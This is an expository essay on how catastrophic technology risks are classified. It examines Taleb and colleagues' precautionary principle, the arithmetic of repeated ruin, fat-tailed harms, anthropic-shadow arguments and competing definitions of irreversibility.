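# Reversible or irreversible, local or global, bottom-up or top-down: how technology risks are classified

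## What are the three distinctions, and why sort technologies by them?

Writers on catastrophic risk often sort technologies with three pairs of terms. The harm can be local or global, and reversible or irreversible. The technology can develop bottom-up, through small changes that people test in one place before the changes spread, or top-down, from a design meant to produce a particular effect. The best-known version comes from Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They wanted to separate the many technologies that regulators can judge by weighing costs against benefits from the few that regulators should all but ban until someone shows they are safe. On their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues list the paper as still under revision and cite the Philippine supreme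 court's use of their principle in judging transgenic organisms, which carry a gene transferred from another organism.

Such a scheme is needed because a technology that nobody has used yet has no accident record, like the crash data insurers use to price car policies. The philosopher Hansson (2005) made this point about nanotechnology, the engineering of devices at the scale of molecules, in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*. Risk analysis was developed for well-defined dangers in familiar technologies, such as a bomb exploding by accident or a certain chemical causing cancer, and it mainly produces probabilities. Critics of nanotechnology feared self-replicating machines that would replace the human race, while enthusiasts hoped for devices that clear arteries. Neither side knew whether anyone could build these things, so there was no probability to estimate.

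David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that society knows too little about a new technology to control it early, but that if society waits until the harms are plain, so many people will have a stake in the technology that it will be difficult to control. This dilemma is real, but it doesn't arise with every new technology. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new machines often do harm in familiar ways, such as burning fuel or leaving known wastes, and chemists can predict what those wastes will do whatever machine produced them. Judging a technology by its kind matters most when the way it causes harm is also new.

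When a technology has no track record, people argue from what could happen. Hansson calls this the "mere possibility argument", and he does not dismiss it. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, a bystander's warning that it might be loaded gives him good reason to stop, even though nobody has grounds to think it is. But an argument of the same form would end research on drug-carrying nanodevices because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use, and it would leave out the patients they might cure. Since a determined critic can imagine a path from nearly any act to a war, regulators need a way to pick out the possibilities that deserve weight. In 1996, Hansson had suggested signs of a serious case: novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with a complex system in balance. The limits in space and time are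 close to the later distinctions between local and global risks and between reversible and irreversible ones.

### Risk, ruin and tails

In ordinary speech, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a risk is a situation in which something bad may happen. Specialists use the word more narrowly, sometimes for the unwanted event itself, as when a doctor calls lung cancer a risk of smoking. Decision theorists use it only for choices where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as in roulette. They use "uncertainty" when the probabilities are unknown, and "ignorance" when some of the possible outcomes are unknown too. Disputes over new technologies mostly concern uncertainty and ignorance, though people usually call them disputes about risk.

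A catastrophe is a very large harm, such as a house fire for a family. Ruin is a loss from which the system exposed to it cannot recover. Taleb and colleagues use the standard example of a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the table; in biology, the example is an extinct species. The size of a loss does not determine whether it is ruin. The extinction of a little-known beetle is ruin for that species. The 1986 reactor fire at Chernobyl killed roughly thirty-five people within a short time and was projected to cause about 4,000 later cancer deaths, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* classes it as "locally catastrophic", and the world's other reactors could go on running.

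Ruin is always the ruin of something in particular. A gambler who loses everything does not ruin the casino, and Taleb and colleagues concede that even the gambler can earn more money to bet with. They reserve their strict rule for cases in which humanity or life on the planet could be lost, with nothing left outside to start again from.

Cost-benefit analysis means listing each option's possible outcomes, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, and choosing the option with the best total. For example, a shopper might refuse a £60 warranty on a washing machine because a one-in-ten chance of a £300 repair costs her only £30 on average. Regulators also apply this method to lives and landscapes, which they value in money by asking what people would pay to protect them or accept as compensation for losing them.

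The method can account for unlikely disasters. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) considers a one in 100,000 chance that 100,000 people will die. The expected loss is one death, and Sunstein thinks removing the risk is worth a lot of money. But the method requires a usable probability and a finite loss. New technologies often have no usable probability, and Taleb and colleagues argue that ruin is not a finite loss, so no benefit, however likely, could make up for it.

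The last pair of terms, thin-tailed and fat-tailed, describes how extreme events can get. A probability distribution gives the chance of each possible size of an event, and its tails cover the rarest sizes. Body weight has thin tails because no person weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth has fat tails because one person can own more than the poorest two billion together. Harms can have either kind of tail. No single day will ever account for 99% of a year's heart attacks, but one pandemic can do more harm than decades of ordinary outbreaks.

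A record without accidents is much weaker evidence of safety when risks are fat-tailed. From the 1980s, economic data looked so steady that the period became known as "the great moderation", and Taleb and colleagues stress that anyone who estimated danger from those data had no warning of the 2008 crash. The lack of an accident record is therefore only part of the difficulty, because a long record can also mislead. A fat tail does not always bring a risk of ruin, however. Wealth has a fat-tailed distribution, but one person's extreme wealth does not cause extinction.

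### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before science has established it. It derives from the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a principle of German environmental policy from the mid-1970s, and by 2003 variations on it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents. The most quoted version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

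Principle 15 is a weak version of the precautionary principle. It rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it doesn't require a developer to prove anything. Because it covers "serious or irreversible" damage, a serious harm can qualify even if it is reversible. It also calls only for "cost-effective" measures, so a government can follow it and still weigh costs.

In 1998 around thirty-five scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and drew up a strong version of the precautionary principle. It drops the condition "serious or irreversible" and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. That need not mean proof beyond all doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the proposer must show safety up to some standard before going ahead, whereas previously an opponent had to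 show harm up to some standard before anyone could stop the activity. Most of the practical disagreement is about how high to set the standard, which remains open.

Between the extremes lie several intermediate rules. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose list Sunstein reproduces, distinguishes four versions:

- uncertainty does not bar regulation;
- regulators add a margin of safety below the level at which harm has appeared;
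- developers must use the best available technology unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk;
- regulators prohibit the activity unless its backers can show the same.

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle. People buy smoke detectors and fasten seat belts without waiting for proof of a fire or a crash, and a rule that lets governments take similar precautions is close to a truism. He objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. It would forbid a new reactor because the reactor might cause harm, but it would also forbid banning the reactor, because the power stations that would run in its place might cause harm too.

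Taleb and colleagues accept part of this. They keep a very strong rule but apply it to fewer cases. They demand "scientific near-certainty" about safety, a stricter test than the Wingspread group's, but only where harm could spread through the whole system and end in irreversible ruin. Principle 15 covers harm that is "serious *or* irreversible", while their rule in effect requires harm to be systemic *and* irreversible. In other cases, precaution becomes one consideration among others. They cite cigarettes as a harm that people could properly weigh against other things, even though there was a precautionary case against smoking long before the evidence was conclusive.

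Narrowing the rule helps answer the objection that it causes paralysis, but the answer is complete only if one option risks ruin and the other doesn't. It also makes the rule's results depend almost entirely on how technologies are classified. A regulator who misclassifies a technology could ban a harmless one or permit one that causes irrecoverable harm.

### The two-column table

The classification itself appears in a table that Taleb and colleagues present as the central idea of their paper. Its principal entries, arranged by subject, are these:

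| Subject | Standard risk management | Precautionary approach |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the harm | Local | Systemic |
| Recovery | Recoverable | Irreversible |
| Extreme events | Thin tails | Fat tails |
| Causes | Independent | Interconnected |
| How the thing came about | Bottom-up, by tinkering | Top-down, by engineering |
| Origin | Evolved | Human-made |
| Method of analysis | Statistics of past events | Fragility |
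| Decision rule | Weigh costs and benefits | Avoid at all costs |

Analysing fragility means asking how damage grows with the size of a shock, whereas a statistician would count past shocks. Taleb and colleagues give the example that a ten-metre fall injures a person far more than ten times as badly as a one-metre fall. An analyst can know this about a body, or a coffee cup, without any record of its previous falls, which makes the approach attractive for technologies that have no track record.

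Most of the table's rows describe a risk by how far the harm goes, whether anyone can recover, and how large the extremes are, but the last two rows prescribe what to do about it. The table's labels also mix description and prescription, since the caption refers to two types of risk while the column headings name two ways of managing risk. A reader who goes down the right-hand column can easily pass from "irreversible" to "avoid at all costs" without noticing that the second is a separate claim that needs its own argument. Someone could agree that a harm would be global and permanent and still want to know how likely it is and what society would give up by avoiding it.

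The descriptive rows also describe different things. Reversible or irreversible describes a harm, local or global describes how far that harm reaches, and bottom-up or top-down describes the process that made the technology, whether or not it causes harm. For example, engineers design a large dam from the top down. If it floods farmland, the harm is local and the farmers may recover. If it wipes out a fish that lived only in that river, the harm is also local, but irreversible. The dam itself can't be classified as simply reversible or irreversible, because its possible harms differ.

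When a technology has no accident record, analysts can only forecast its reach and permanence, but they can look up how it was made from the first day. The bottom-up or top-down distinction is therefore a useful early sign of the other two, if it correlates with them. Taleb, Read and colleagues believe it does. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle* (2014), they told a biologist who had criticised the paper that they sort processes by probabilistic structure, separating engineering from step-by-step selection, and not by chemistry or biology. They also hold that analysts can establish reach in advance, from the connections along which harm could travel, without knowing what the harm will be.

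The paper attributes fat tails to top-down, engineered design, but its own examples give some reason to doubt this. They are pandemics, invasive species, financial crises and monoculture, the planting of one crop over huge areas. Nobody designed the pandemics, and the crash of 2008 grew out of the separate decisions of many firms. The examples all involve connection, but they don't all have a designer. A second, smaller table in the same paper leaves out design. It crosses local and systemic exposure with thin and fat tails, and the precautionary principle applies in only one of the four resulting boxes, where exposure is systemic and tails are fat. This table therefore allows for mixed cases that don't fit the two columns of the first.

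It is still unclear whether careful people would draw the boundary within each pair in the same place, and whether knowing how a technology is classified under one distinction is good evidence of how it is classified under another. If it isn't, a regulator who knows only that a technology came from a laboratory doesn't know much about how far its harms would spread or how long they would last.

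## Why would a global and irreversible harm call for a different rule?

The argument for a special rule begins with arithmetic about repeated risks. Suppose an activity carries a chance p of ruin each time someone does it, that p never changes, and that one occasion has no influence on the next. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p. To survive n exposures a person has to survive every one of them, which has a chance of (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin at some point along the way is therefore

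1 − (1 − p)^n.

Taleb and colleagues use one in ten thousand as their example of a small risk. At that level the chance of ruin builds up as follows:

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

The table applies to what people call one-off risks. If someone accepts a one in ten thousand chance of ruin and survives, they have the same reason to accept it when they face the same choice the next day. Each decision looks sensible by itself, but anyone who keeps accepting the risk will almost certainly be ruined. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

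The risk of ordinary losses adds up in the same way. A shop with a one in ten thousand chance of a burglary each day will very probably have one within 46,000 days, or about 126 years. But the owner can replace the stock and reopen, whereas ruin is what mathematicians call an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave. A gambler who has lost all his money can't place another bet, even if he would have won the next ten.

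### From permanent harm to infinite harm

Taleb and colleagues then measure harm by adding up the destruction for as long as it lasts. A flood that costs farmers £1 million a year for three years does £3 million of harm. If the destruction lasts for ever, the sum has no limit, and they call the harm infinite. They also treat harm as growing without limit as the destroyed share of a system approaches 100%. They argue that destroying a whole system is much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because total destruction also removes the system's future.

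Cost-benefit analysis is useless when a possible harm is infinite, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can balance. Better knowledge of the probability doesn't help much, because an analyst whose best estimate is zero still gets an infinite expected loss unless they are certain of that estimate. Taleb and colleagues therefore apply their rule to potential global ruin however large or small the probability is, and whether or not it is known. In their view, the only acceptable strategy is to avoid actions that can end in ruin, or to change those actions until they can't.

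### How connection fattens the tail

If a thousand villages stand far apart and each has a 1% chance a year of burning down, about ten burn in an average year, and a year in which thirty burn would come less than once in a million years. If dry forest connects the villages, so that each year there is a 1% chance that they all burn together and otherwise none does, the average is still ten a year. But most years now pass without a fire, and any fire destroys all thousand villages.

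Taleb and colleagues explain the difference with the central limit theorem. Under its conditions, the sum of many independent effects clusters around its average in a bell-shaped curve, which has thin tails. When the effects depend on each other, one failure can set off the next, and the theorem no longer applies. Independence alone doesn't guarantee thin tails, although Taleb and colleagues say it does. Their own appendix defines fat tails using independent variables, and the largest one still accounts for nearly all of an extreme total. The scattered villages are safe partly because their fires are independent and partly because no fire can destroy more than one village, and connecting them removes both protections.

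On this account, natural shocks have mostly stayed local because oceans, mountains and deserts stop a forest fire or a blight from crossing the planet. The exceptions are mass extinctions, millions of years apart, when an asteroid strike or huge eruptions spread dust and gas through the air and sea. Shipping and air travel now connect regions that used to be separate. Taleb and colleagues go further and claim that interdependence raises the probability of ruin "ultimately to the point of certainty", but they offer no calculation to support this, and not every connection raises the risk. Trade, for example, lets a region whose harvest fails import grain from elsewhere.

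Taleb and colleagues argue that distrust of climate models is a reason to do more about climate change, though people who distrust the models often take it as a reason to do less. Their reasoning is that a less reliable forecast leaves more room for extreme outcomes, good and bad, and an extremely good outcome can't make up for ruin. With thin tails this hardly matters. More uncertainty might raise the chance of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30, which is ten billion times higher but still negligible. With fat tails the chance is higher to start with, so the same loss of confidence can raise it enough to matter.

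Their smaller table, which combines reach and tails, grades the four boxes as follows:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | I: safe | II: safe, but take calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | III: safe, but manage the risk rigorously | IV: apply the precautionary principle |

A forest fire belongs in box III, because one fire can burn more than hundreds of others together but still stop at the coast. Box III is "safe" only for the world as a whole, since the people who live in the forest may lose everything. A government may be able to move an activity from box IV to box III, where ordinary risk management is enough, by putting up barriers that stop shocks from spreading. Taleb and colleagues recommend doing this where possible.

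The table identifies harms that could reach the whole system, but it doesn't show whether the system could recover, and the arithmetic of ruin depends on that. The 2008 financial crash was systemic and fat-tailed, which puts it in box IV, but the world's economies recovered. Taleb and colleagues mean their strict rule only for irreversible ruin, so a regulator who used the four boxes alone would apply it more often than they intend.

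### Risks that shrink, and the risk of standing still

That arithmetic depends just as much on p staying the same. Suppose instead that the first exposure carries a 1% chance of ruin and each later one is half as risky as the one before. The chances of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on never add up to more than 2%, so the total chance of ruin stays just under 2% even if the exposures never end.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the general condition for long-run survival, which is that the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe, summed over all future time, must be finite. A falling risk doesn't guarantee this. If the first exposure carries a 1% chance of ruin, the second a half of 1%, the third a third of 1% and so on, the sum grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain. But the chance of ruin reaches one half only after something like 10^30 exposures,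 so a regulator may learn nothing about the next thousand years from a proof that ruin is eventually certain.

The ruin calculation is a good objection to accepting the same risk again and again. It is a weaker objection to accepting a risk once, or to a policy that keeps total risk within a fixed limit. Taleb and colleagues could fairly answer that people who plan to stop taking a risk often continue. Whether a society can keep to such a limit depends on its institutions, and probability theory can't settle it.

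The same mathematics also gives a reason not to freeze technology. If the world already carries some steady risk of catastrophe, a society that stopped developing technology would face that risk every year, and the sum of the yearly risks would grow without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that once any risky technology exists, further development can lower the total risk, because protective inventions arrive sooner and richer societies will spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero.

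The model's results depend on which technologies speed up. In the 2024 version, all technologies advance together. The paper shows that if dangerous technologies arrive sooner and protective ones don't, a future with some chance of survival can become one with none. The model therefore can't establish that any particular invention is worth its risk, but it does show that refusing an invention isn't automatically the safe choice.

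Forrester (2019), in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, makes a related objection taken from the physicist David Deutsch. He argues that precaution means treating existing knowledge as basically sound, although it may contain mistakes that could destroy civilisation, and that people find such mistakes by inventing and criticising new ideas. He adds that natural evolution offers no protection, since it produced the Black Death, which killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europe's people. His general point is reasonable, but the Black Death supports it less well, because Europe recovered, and Taleb and colleagues would expect nature to produce terrible harms that stop short of ruin.

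They also reply to the concern about inaction. When a threat of ruin is real, they advise people to remove its cause, because a new intervention may bring new systemic risks. This is sensible where people are the cause and can stop, but it doesn't help with asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the chance of natural events causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. That risk is low, but people can't eliminate it by stopping something they do.

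### Tiny chances and infinite losses

If the loss is infinite, any chance of it, however small, is enough for the rule to forbid an action, so the rule forbids nearly everything. Before the Large Hadron Collider began its test run in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that could end humanity. Some sued, and the courts dismissed their claims. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, thinks that the laboratory, CERN, was right to go ahead, but doubts that anyone could be 100% certain that the critics were wrong. With an infinite loss, even that small doubt would have been enough for the rule to forbid running the machine. The rule would also have forbidden stopping it, since physicists might one day need what they learned there to avert another catastrophe.

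Taleb and colleagues answer several everyday versions of this objection, including the claim that a strict rule would keep people at home because crossing the road is risky. They reply that people look before they cross, and that one person's death doesn't cause everyone else to step into traffic. Road deaths across a population have thin tails, and each person would eventually have died anyway. This answers the usual form of the objection, because the rule protects humanity, while crossing a road threatens an individual.

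Another version of the objection relies on the butterfly effect, the idea that a tiny disturbance can grow into a storm. If so, scratching one's nose might end life on Earth. Taleb and colleagues reply that this sort of chaos occurs in systems with few variables. The Earth has an enormous number of small-scale variables for every large-scale one, and a small disturbance can grow only under special conditions. They also argue that life has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years, so an ordinary one ending it is "practically of probability zero".

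That is a good reason to stop worrying about nose-scratching, but it is inconsistent with treating the harm as infinite. A record without failures can show that a chance is small, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in N trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 in N. Three billion years without the end of life therefore supports a yearly risk below about one in a billion. But a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss. Most sensible people would set such a chance aside, as Taleb and colleagues do, but doing so means no longer treating the loss as infinite.

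People can also use nature's record to argue that a complex machine is safe. CERN's safety review argued that everything the collider would do had already happened in nature many times during the Earth's lifetime. Taleb and colleagues make the same argument about scratching one's nose. Whether the record covers a new activity depends on how closely the activity resembles what has already happened in nature, and people can disagree about that.

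If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, a plan with a one in two chance of extinction and a plan with a one in a trillion chance both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the second. To avoid this, the philosophers Bartha, DesRoches and Steel drop infinite numbers and rank options in two steps. They choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe, and they compare ordinary costs and benefits only when those chances are equal.

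This version gives sensible advice about the two plans, but Stefánsson argues that it lets a minute difference in the chance of catastrophe outweigh any benefit. One remedy is to ignore chances below some cut-off, such as one in a billion. But then a project just above the cut-off is banned however much good it would do, while one just below it is judged on its merits. If the cut-off is vague, each tiny increase in risk looks acceptable compared with the previous level, but enough of them add up to a risk that nobody would accept. A regulator following the rule would prefer each step to the one before it and the first step to the last, so its preferences would be circular. Taleb's gambler, who accepts one small bet after another, has much the same problem. Stefánsson presents the objection as a theoretical drawback and allows that the two-step rule may still work well in practice when nobody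 can estimate the probabilities.

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) extends results by the philosopher Martin Peterson. One version of the principle he examines rules out whichever of two acts is more likely to end in catastrophe and allows both when the chances are equal. Suppose two vaccine programmes carry the same small chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to cure its patients. This version permits either programme. Yet it is hard to deny that, other things being equal, people should choose the one more likely to bring the better result. Stewart proves that this requirement conflicts with that version of the principle even when many probabilities and values can't be compared. The two-step rule avoids this particular conflict because it breaks ties by ordinary benefits. The proof therefore counts against one careless wording of the principle, and Stewart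 has a further result against a different wording.

### What the Earth's survival can show

The reply about "practically zero" chances relies on the long survival of life, which some writers think is much weaker evidence than it seems. Taleb and colleagues remark that had the Earth not survived its variations, "we would not be here". Because only survivors can look back, people would find an unbroken record behind them whether the danger had been small or enormous.

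Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the resulting error might be. In their example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among a thousand such planets, the volcano erupts on 500, and observers survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption leaves 550 with observers. Only 9% of these have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the event, the larger the gap, and for an event that would certainly kill everyone, they conclude that people should place no confidence in estimates based on history. The anthropic shadow is their term for the part of the record hidden because no humans would have survived to observe it.

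*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about physical disasters that could destroy the planet. It tried to avoid the anthropic shadow by using the date when the Earth formed instead of the fact that the Earth has survived. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (Kent, 2005) replied that we can't infer how often such catastrophes happen from the date of formation.

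Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow makes no difference. Survivors' records contain fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet know that each eruption leaves them a 10% chance of survival. They have lived through eleven periods and find one eruption in the record. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% or 9%.

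- Living through eleven periods is about 280 times more likely if the chance is 9%.
- Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption is about four times more likely if the chance is 50%.
- Taken together, the evidence favours 9% by about 70 to one.

Someone who had never heard of the anthropic shadow, and compared one eruption in eleven periods with the two possible rates, would also get 70 to one. The earlier calculation by Ćirković and colleagues is correct, but it works out what survivors will see when the danger is already known. The inhabitants have to infer the danger from what they see.

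Whether survival is evidence of safety depends on how the survivors were chosen. If a researcher looks for 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack shows nothing about the diet, because he would have found some 100-year-olds whether or not the diet helped. If he had picked the same people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks humanity's position is closer to the second case. He imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth and who studies the same geological record as we do. She should conclude that the danger from volcanoes is low, and so should a human, who has essentially the same evidence.

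Thomas admits that one step is open to dispute, namely what people should infer from the bare fact that they exist, or from being one person and not another. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that the simple historical estimate is probably sound, though with some worry about disagreeing with so many clever people. However, the worked example is hard to fault, and Thomas has the better case on the published arguments. People can also check the record against evidence that doesn't depend on their own survival, such as the number of asteroids astronomers can see crossing Earth's orbit.

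If Thomas is right, the planet's history is fair evidence that natural disasters capable of ending life are rare. That supports what Taleb and colleagues say about ordinary variations, but it is little evidence that new technologies are safe. After N trials without a failure, the risk per trial could still be about 3/N, so twenty years of safe use can't exclude a yearly risk of 15%. Taleb and colleagues make the same point with Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger doesn't prove that the gun is empty.

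### If ruin is very bad but finite

There are good reasons to treat even human extinction as a finite loss. Stefánsson quotes the philosopher and economist John Broome, who argues that a finite species on a finite planet can suffer only a finite amount of harm. A permanent loss is infinite only if what was lost would otherwise have lasted forever without losing value. Treating every permanent effect as infinite also leads to implausible conclusions. The extinction of an obscure beetle would be infinitely bad, and the eradication of smallpox, if it lasts, would be infinitely good. Taleb and colleagues say gains are "necessarily finite", but they don't explain why a permanent gain should be finite when a permanent harm isn't.

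If the loss is finite, its probability matters again. Suppose extinction counts only as the deaths of the eight billion people now alive. A one in ten thousand chance of extinction then equals 800,000 expected deaths, and hardly any invention would justify that. An invention that saves a thousand lives would be worth its risk only if the chance of extinction were below one in eight million.

Counting future generations makes the standard stricter still. Tegmark and Bostrom described a one in a trillion yearly chance of destroying the Earth in a physics experiment as "reassuringly small". Kent objected that accepting such a risk would be far out of line with established policy on radiation and other risks. Counting only the roughly six billion people then living, the expected toll is less than a hundredth of a death a year. If a million billion people might live in the future, including them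 raises it to about a thousand deaths a year. How much those possible lives count is a moral question, and the answer can change the result far more than any refinement of the physics.

Much of the original argument holds without assuming an infinite loss. Small risks of ruin accumulate when people keep accepting them, so a regulator should look at the whole series of decisions, not just the latest one. In a connected system, a single failure can reach everyone. And people can't learn from ruin by trial and error, because the first clear evidence would come too late to use. This last point may be the strongest, because it applies to any loss that would leave nobody to correct it, whatever value an economist puts on that loss.

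A weaker burden of proof still applies. Someone who wants to run a risk of extinction should have to show that the chance is extremely small. A laboratory's good record over a few years can't show that, and neither can a safety analysis on its own if the standard is one in eight million and one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake. So for most inventions with modest benefits, a regulator who treats ruin as a finite loss will be nearly as strict as Taleb and colleagues.

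The two approaches differ most when every option carries some chance of ruin. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids might have a one in ten million chance of causing a global catastrophe but remove a one in a million chance of an impact that ends human life. If both losses are infinite, the expected loss is infinite whether or not anyone builds the system, so comparing expected losses doesn't show which choice is better. If the losses are finite and about equal, building the system cuts the expected loss by about nine-tenths.

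## When is a harm irreversible?

The arithmetic of ruin applies only to losses from which nobody recovers, so a regulator using it must be able to recognise them. Taken literally, "irreversible" does not help, because time runs in one direction and every event is therefore irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working. He can work the next day, but he cannot get that afternoon back. A government that builds a road in May can tear it up in June, but it cannot change how the land was used in May.

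One can also argue that nothing is irreversible, because with unlimited time, energy and money people could in principle undo the effects of any change. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, treat this as a puzzle to resolve before any discussion of ethics. A rule against irreversible acts would forbid everything if the passing of time were enough to make an act irreversible, and nothing if a remote possibility of repair were enough to make it reversible.

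It can also be unclear whether replacing a broken object reverses the harm. If a guest breaks his host's snail tongs and buys a new pair, the host can eat snails as well as before, but he doesn't have his old tongs back. Whether the guest has undone the damage depends on whether the host wanted that particular pair.

Not every irreversible change is a harm. Pols and Romijn mention education, which people can't easily undo and seldom want to. Some irreversible harms are also too small to matter. Sunstein observes that the loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet nobody proposes a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. He concludes that, on the everyday understanding of irreversibility, permanence makes a serious harm worse but can't make a trivial one serious.

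### Three senses of the word and two reasons to care

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, found that writers on sustainable development and the precautionary principle use "irreversibility" in three senses, which he calls thermodynamic, medical and economic. For each sense, he worked out what kinds of things the term applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or also evaluative.

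In thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, "irreversible" describes processes that don't reverse by themselves, such as milk mixing into coffee. Every real process is irreversible to some degree, whether or not it harms anyone. This definition can't separate one technology from another, because it applies to both boiling a kettle and wiping out a species.

Doctors call a condition irreversible when no treatment can restore what the patient has lost. That depends on the treatments available, because a stopped heart was final until doctors learned to restart it. It also depends on what people will do. According to the Hastings Center's *Ethics and Brain Injury*, an international definition of death now uses "permanent" where an American model law of 1980 used "irreversible". A loss is permanent if function can't resume by itself and nobody will intervene to restore it. If a patient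 has refused resuscitation and their heart stops, doctors won't restart it, even though they might be able to. Similarly, many rivers stay polluted because nobody will pay to clean them, although engineers know how.

Economists use "irreversible" to describe sunk costs, meaning money that the spender can't get back. A firm can't resell an advertising campaign, but it can resell its vans at a loss and withdraw the full amount it put in a bank account. In this sense irreversibility is a matter of degree, and accountants can measure it.

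Sunstein gives two reasons to care about irreversibility beyond the size of the harm. One is that an irreversible act destroys option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The other is that some things can't be replaced. Someone who mourns the loss of the tiger doesn't think of it as a financial loss that money could make good. Sunstein calls such losses incommensurable, because people don't value the things lost on the same scale as money. He denies that this makes them infinitely valuable, since people will give up only a limited amount to save a species.

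These two reasons often apply together, but either can apply without the other. The owner of a half-built factory loses flexibility because the money is sunk, but loses nothing unique because anyone can build another like it. If a fire destroys a painting that everyone already understood and admired, no option value is lost because there was nothing more to learn about its worth, but the painting is still irreplaceable. A copy might be available, but Sunstein (2018) remarks in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that what people can do about such losses is sometimes "not enough".

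Option value and uniqueness also lead to different advice. Option value is a reason to pay a specific premium for flexibility, which an analyst can try to calculate. Uniqueness gives no figure, but it is a reason to stop officials from treating the loss as just another cost. Sunstein thinks option value suits climate change better and uniqueness suits extinction. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applies both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

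### What environmental scientists mean by it

In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) checked how carefully natural scientists use the terms. They read 996 articles in full. In 91, irreversibility or reversibility had a substantive role, for example as the research question or as a way of classifying the results. Of those 91, 74.7% did not define the term. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, 38% of them in a warning.

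The figure of 74.7% probably overstates the confusion. More than half of the 91 articles give a timescale of decades, centuries or millennia for the changes they describe, which supplies much of what a definition would. Buhr and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may also share an unwritten meaning. But people outside the specialism may misunderstand a finding. A researcher who thinks in centuries may call a damaged wetland reversible, and a manager with a five-year budget may then expect it to recover within five years. Philosophers haven't settled the concept either. Jodoin (2024) returned to it in *A Conceptualisation of Irreversibility for Sustainable Development*, seventeen years after Manson's paper.

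Buhr and colleagues found two meanings of "irreversible" in use. In the categorical sense, a change is irreversible if nobody can undo it by any means, and extinction is the usual example. In the relative sense, it is irreversible if nobody can undo it within a stated time, at a stated cost or with stated means. The melting of a glacier is irreversible in the relative sense for anyone now alive, although the ice may return in a later age.

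Fewer harms are categorically irreversible than it might appear. Buhr and colleagues include heavy water pollution, which seems wrong, since people have cleaned up badly polluted water. Even extinction has become a little less certain to belong in this category, because some geneticists claim they will be able to bring species back. If they produced an animal very like a mammoth, people would have to decide whether the mammoth had returned or had only been replaced by something similar.

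Most disputes therefore concern the relative sense, in which whether a harm counts as irreversible depends on the limits someone chooses. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, has changed its definition. Its fifth assessment report defined a change as irreversible if natural recovery took substantially longer than the change itself. Its sixth compares the recovery time with "the time scale of interest" instead. Suppose a fire destroys a forest in a day and the trees grow back in eighty years. Read literally, the older definition makes the damage irreversible. Under the newer one, the damage is irreversible for a planner concerned with the next ten years but reversible for one concerned with the next three centuries.

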